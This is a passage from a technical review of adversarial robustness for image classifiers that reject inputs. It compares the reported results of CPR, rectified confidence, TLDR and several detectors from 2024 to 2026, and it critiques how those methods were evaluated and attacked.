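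The ramp figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they rely on a straight line between half the budget and the full budget. The base network's margins suggest that most rejections begin only at about 0.2 per pixel. If rejections were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.3, CPR's loss would be roughly 0.21 under the linear ramp and 0.09 under the squared one. The first would still be twice the loss of the network without rejection, and the second would be slightly below that network's loss.

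Forced rejection is a much smaller problem on the colour images, where CPR's radius is small. When every rejection counts as an error, CPR scores only 1 to 3 points below its base network on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Chen and colleagues tested their own method, but they attacked it with more objectives than they used on any competitor. They trained each network once and measured robustness on 1,000 images, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The order of rectified confidence, the three-term loss and the plain threshold is therefore uncertain. Sampling error does not easily explain CPR's lead of about 7 points over a threshold, especially because the systems were tested on the same images.

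Variation between training runs is harder to judge. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* trained larger networks three times each, and the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was usually below one point, but it was 7.8 points for one TRADES configuration. This variation affects the comparison between CPR and a threshold less, because a lucky run would help both.

The summary of the CPR paper reports that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This figure is relative and corresponds to a fall from 0.849 to 0.787 at 16/255, or about 6 points.

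### What the inventors of rectified confidence found

Pang and colleagues reported that rectified confidence did slightly better than a plain threshold, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it did slightly worse. Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is far larger than ResNet-20 despite the lower number in its name. They also used a different measure, the accuracy among accepted images when the system accepts 95% of the images it classifies correctly. The first two columns below show results under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts. The third shows results under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

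| Training and detector | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 57.3% | 34.8% | not reported |
| Adversarial training, rectified | 58.2% | 35.3% | 56.2% |
| TRADES, confidence | 57.6% | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES, rectified | 58.5% | 38.1% | 54.8% |
| CCAT, confidence | 51.7% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| CCAT, rectified | 53.9% | 48.0% | 36.5% |
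| CARL | 51.7% | 30.4% | 46.2% |
| *ATRO* | 36.0% | 21.4% | 32.5% |

Rectifying improved scores by about a point at most, except on CCAT. Together with the 1.2-point loss in the other comparison, this suggests that the second head makes little difference. The two teams agree more clearly about CCAT. Its score fell from 51.7% to 34.2% under the multi-target attack, even though that attack did not aim at the detector.

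Pang and colleagues' comparison is one of the few that include CARL, which did worse than a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. They retuned the competing methods themselves, so I would not treat the size of the gap as settled.

At 16/255, their figures for thresholds are two to three times those of Chen and colleagues, even though their measure gives less credit for rejections. The larger network probably explains part of the difference, and the weaker attack much of the rest.

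Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks on the classifier and the detector together, each with 500 steps and ten restarts, and reported that rectified confidence still outperformed the other methods. In another test, they searched for the smallest successful perturbation on CIFAR-10. Fooling the classifier took an ℓ2 distance of 0.87, and fooling the detector as well took 3.28. But to count as fooling the detector, an image had to score above the training set's median, which half of the training images would fail to do. The second distance is therefore weak evidence about a detector that accepts 95% of correct answers. None of these tests counted rejecting a small perturbation as an error.

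### Learning from the test inputs

A system that receives its inputs in batches can also use transduction, which means learning from the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. An attacker may already have perturbed these inputs. *Best of Both Worlds* (Palumbo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined transduction with rejection, and *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) analysed the combination more fully.

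TLDR trains a network for each batch. It combines adversarial training on the labelled images with a penalty for any change in the network's prediction when a test input is perturbed within the budget. It then rejects inputs near the decision boundary, as CPR does.

The theory uses a rejection radius of $\varepsilon/3$. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$ to $z$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. Let $z'$ be the point one third of the way from $x$ to $z$, and suppose the classifier is correct everywhere within $\varepsilon/3$ of $z'$. Since $z'$ and $z$ are at most $2\varepsilon/3$ apart, the regions of radius $\varepsilon/3$ around them share a point, and the classifier is correct at that point. If its prediction is the same throughout the region around $z$, that prediction must be correct. If its prediction changes within the region, the system rejects $z$, so the attack fails in both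 cases.

For two classes, with $n$ training images and $n$ test images, Palumbo and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{d\,\log(2n) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a set of labels the available classifiers can fit. The corresponding bound for rejection alone grows exponentially with a similar quantity. The theorem needs some available classifier to have zero robust error at $2\varepsilon/3$, whereas the earlier result for transduction alone needed this at $2\varepsilon$. The catch is that the system sees only $z$ and does not know where $z'$ is. It has to find a classifier that works for every possible $z'$, and there may be none.

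Palumbo and colleagues tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of $\varepsilon/4$. Their attacker trained copies of the defence on the perturbed images, attacked the copies, and repeated this ten times. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, TLDR had a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 63.4% for a fixed network with the same rejection rule, 54.1% for the best method with transduction alone, and 44.8% for plain adversarial training.

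Learning from the test images contributed very little of this gain. Removing that part of the loss lowered robust accuracy only to 72.5%, and made no difference without rejection. Most of the advantage over a fixed network seems to come from making the attacker choose the perturbations before the final network exists. That may be realistic for a batch of files processed overnight, but not for a car, which cannot train a new network for each road sign.

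Palumbo and colleagues cite as evidence that their evaluation is reliable the fact that the score is below 79%, the limit set by Tramèr's halved-budget test with the classifiers of the time. This is weak support, because Tramèr's construction assumes a fixed system. They also did not penalize rejecting perturbed images, so on MNIST their fixed network with rejection scored 96.8% under attack while rejecting 85.2% of inputs.

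### A stronger attack on CPR's rule

In the same paper, Palumbo and colleagues, who include four of CPR's inventors, report the closest thing to a re-attack on CPR. They attacked a fixed, adversarially trained network that rejects inputs near its decision boundary. Their attack adds a distance term to the cross-entropy, which rises as the correct class becomes less likely. The term measures how far the perturbed image is from the point within the rejection radius where the top two classes are most nearly tied. This distance is largest when the boundary lies outside the radius, which is also when the system accepts the input.

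On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left the system with 59.2%, PGD on cross-entropy with 52.4% and the new attack with 45.8%. The new attack can also reportedly do much better than a multi-target attack very similar to the main outer attack in the CPR evaluation.

The same paper reports 63.4% for what appears to be the same kind of system under the same attack, which is hard to reconcile with the 45.8%. If the lower figure is right, the rejection rule added only one point to plain adversarial training. This is a good reason to test CPR with this attack before relying on its 9-point gain, although the result does not apply directly to CPR because the radius was 2/255 rather than 1.4/255 and the training differed.

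### Evaluations from 2024 to 2026

The more recent evaluations below cover larger networks and newer detectors, but none of them attacks CPR again or counts rejecting a small perturbation as an error.

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting an image classifier's answer only if CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, picks the same class. The paper reports significant gains in robustness in tests on thirteen classifiers, including leading robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its adaptive attack tries to make both models pick the same wrong class.

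An attacker who only wants a rejection has a much easier task. Villani and colleagues note that CLIP alone has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. When CLIP is wrong, the combined system can only reject the image or return a wrong answer, so it would score zero if rejections counted as errors up to the full budget, however robust its classifier.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports much larger gains from adding a detector to adversarially trained classifiers. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, the system correctly classified or detected 83.1% of attacked images, while the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 55.9%. Another classifier, with 6.8% robust accuracy, reached 77.4% with the detector. By Tramèr's argument, this second result would imply that a slow classifier exists with roughly 77% robust accuracy at half the perturbation budget, apart from any losses on clean images. It seems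 more likely that the attack was poor at evading the detector.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* tests whether more robust networks are also better at recognizing their own errors. It compares seven training methods on WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network than ResNet-20, and scores each by how often it accepts wrong answers across all thresholds. On average over clean and attacked images, one recent method was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training (69.9% versus 68.1%) but had a slightly worse rejection score. The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training, improved both measures, with 71.8% accuracy.

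The other methods still rejected poorly under attack. With risk limited to 5%, the best of three strong competitors could accept only 26% of attacked images. These results come from AutoAttack, and an attack on the rejection threshold would probably reduce the share accepted further.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their detector directly, with three training runs on each data set. On CIFAR-10 it accepted about 57% of the attacked images, and this rate barely changed under two other kinds of ℓ∞ attack. The rate was similar on SVHN and slightly lower, at 51%, on the photo data set STL-10. Four simpler detectors accepted 97% to 100% when attacked in the same way. Most of this difference came from training the verifier on attacks designed to evade it. Without that training, acceptance on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in the run they examined.

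The system's results can be roughly converted for comparison with CPR. The ordinary classifier was right on 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images, targeted attacks fooled it at least 96% of the time, and the system accepted about 57% of those attacks. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most about 42%, and subtracting rejected clean images would lower it further. That is below CPR's 56.7% and even the 47.6% of plain adversarial training, though the ordinary classifier is about 8 points more accurate on clean images. Each attack aimed at only one wrong class, so an attacker free to choose among all nine would probably do better.
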